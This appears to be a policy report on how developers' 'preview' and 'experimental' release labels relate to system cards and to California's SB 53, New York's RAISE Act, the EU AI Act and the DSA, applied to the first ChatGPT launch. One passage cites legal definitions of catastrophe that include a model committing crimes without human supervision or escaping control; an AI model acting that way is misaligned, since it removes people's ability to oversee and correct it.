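| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Preview | Partners chosen by Anthropic | System card, 244 pages |

Since at least 2025, then, OpenAI has not treated the "preview" label as a reason to skip a system card. But in April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 to developers without one, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. Agarwal and her colleagues had used much the same reasoning about ChatGPT. Unlike "preview", "frontier" describes the model itself, but OpenAI still decides for itself which models qualify.

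### Google's "experimental" model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and done red-teaming.

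Google published a card on 16 April, though by Doshi's explanation it could have waited until the model became generally available in June. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told TechCrunch that the card contained very little and had arrived weeks after the public got the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a transparency pledge that it and other developers had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

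If Doshi was right, the label delayed only the publication of the test results, which is a much smaller fault than releasing an untested model. Her claim that the release was limited was the weak part of her explanation. Within days, Google had opened the model to everyone who used its Gemini app, so by the time she spoke, the release was limited mainly by its "experimental" label. A popular chatbot can also gain millions of users in three weeks, before anyone outside the company sees the test results.

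### Previews that do restrict access

Developers have limited who can use the strongest models of 2026 or what those models will do. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case, because it went only to partners and Anthropic could list everyone who had it.

OpenAI restricted one ability of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the unfinished model. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Subscribers received a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI then held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

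These restrictions depend on how dangerous OpenAI and Anthropic found the model, and they limit the audience directly, which ChatGPT's "research preview" label never did. But they leave everyday risks roughly unchanged. Astra's ordinary version could go to a huge audience, and refusing to write hacking tools doesn't protect users from bad medical advice.

### What counts as a release in California and New York

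California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a transparency report before or when they "deploy" a new model.

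A developer with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of those risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, regardless of its price, label or number of users. But the definition excludes giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company releasing a research preview might try to use this exclusion. OpenAI's stated reason for releasing ChatGPT, to learn from users' feedback, sounds a lot like evaluation.

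The argument would probably fail for a public chatbot. Most of the million people who signed up wanted help with tasks such as homework or writing a poem, and evaluated the model only incidentally. Developers also collect feedback on nearly every product they release, so if collecting feedback were enough to qualify for the exclusion, hardly any release would count as deployment and the reporting duty would rarely apply. The exclusion fits a contractor who red-teams a model, or perhaps the 50 friends and family who tried ChatGPT before launch. But the text leaves unclear whether the developer's or the user's purpose matters, and a preview for a few thousand volunteers who had agreed to report faults would be a harder case.

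New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law, with the same exclusion and thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. Because that rule covers development, a developer could not avoid it by calling a release an evaluation.

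Neither law specifies how many tests a developer must run. Each requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own standard, so a company with an undemanding standard would have little testing to do.

Both laws' definitions of catastrophic risk also leave out the harms that grew with ChatGPT's audience. A catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping control. Serious injuries to 51 people who followed the same bad medical advice in separate conversations would not qualify.

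Under both laws, a developer need not count the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than a foundation model, the broad class of models that includes GPT-3.5. A developer could therefore point to a chemistry textbook, but not to an older chatbot that gave the same answer. The argument that ChatGPT added little to what was already available relies on the second kind of comparison, because Agarwal and Schulman compared ChatGPT with GPT-3.5.

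### What counts as a release in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies more widely than the American laws, because several of its duties do not depend on a model being at the frontier. A developer places a model "on the market" when it first makes it available in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, this includes anything a company supplies in the course of business, even for free. A free demo from a company that sells AI would almost certainly count.

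The Act has two research exemptions, which AGORA also reproduces. One covers systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but excludes testing in real-world conditions, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. A public research preview fits neither exemption well. Its makers may learn from it, but research is hardly the sole purpose of a chatbot that anyone can use to write emails, and the product has already been released.

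The Act allows a kind of preview called testing in real-world conditions. This is a temporary trial outside the laboratory, and it does not count as placing a system on the market if the developer meets certain conditions. The developer's testing plan must cover how the trial will be monitored, whom it will include, where it will take place and how long it will last. The Act also defines informed consent, which participants must be free to refuse. This option is for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for trials supervised by a public authority, so a general chatbot would not normally qualify. The ChatGPT preview generally lacked these conditions, especially a limit on the number of people and an end date.

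Stricter duties, including adversarial testing, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. It considers the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the number of business and end users, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

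Under the AI Act, the number of users therefore matters mainly once a company has them. A forecast of 50,000 users doesn't change the company's duties, but the Commission could add to them if the company unexpectedly gets 50 million.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, depends much more directly on user numbers. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT in that group as a very large online search engine, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce risks that include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, kinds of harm that OpenAI's framework and the American laws mostly don't cover. Independent auditors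 must check the work, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, a law firm's analysis.

The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a question, which makes it a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. An article on Mondaq concluded that what a service does matters more than what its provider calls it. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*, by the time of the decision OpenAI was reporting about 159 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for a "very large" search engine.

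### ChatGPT's launch under today's rules

If OpenAI released the first ChatGPT today, exactly as it did in November 2022, the American laws would probably not apply, because the model was too small. OpenAI has not published the computing power used to train GPT-3.5, but there is a good estimate for GPT-3. Training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

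6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to have passed the American threshold, which would have required more than 300 times as much training compute. It is also unlikely to have passed the European threshold for systemic risk, which would have required about 32 times as much. OpenAI was also far below the revenue limit for the fuller American duties. Reuters reported in December 2022 that the company expected $200 million in revenue the following year.

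| Rule | What brings a release under it | The first ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model; safeguards depend on its abilities | Tests at most, and probably no special safeguards |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Not covered |
| AI Act, basic duties | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU, paid or free | Covered |
| AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | Probably not covered at launch |
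| DSA, strictest rules | 45 million monthly users in the EU, for a platform or search engine | Not covered |

The AI Act's basic duties would have made the most difference. A developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. OpenAI would have had to record the red-teaming and the "limited evaluations" that Schulman described, but not publish them. It would not have had to run more tests, but a regulator could have seen how few there were. In fact, OpenAI had no such duty for GPT-3.5, and the Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

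The DSA would not have covered the launch, for two reasons. The first ChatGPT could not search the web, so the Commission's "hybrid service" argument would not have applied. The law also counts users as a six-month average, which rises slowly when a service grows suddenly. If a service's EU audience grew by 10 million a month, from 10 million in its first month to 60 million in its sixth, the average would be 35 million, still below the threshold. After designation, the service would have another four months to comply, whereas ChatGPT reached its first million users about five days after launch.
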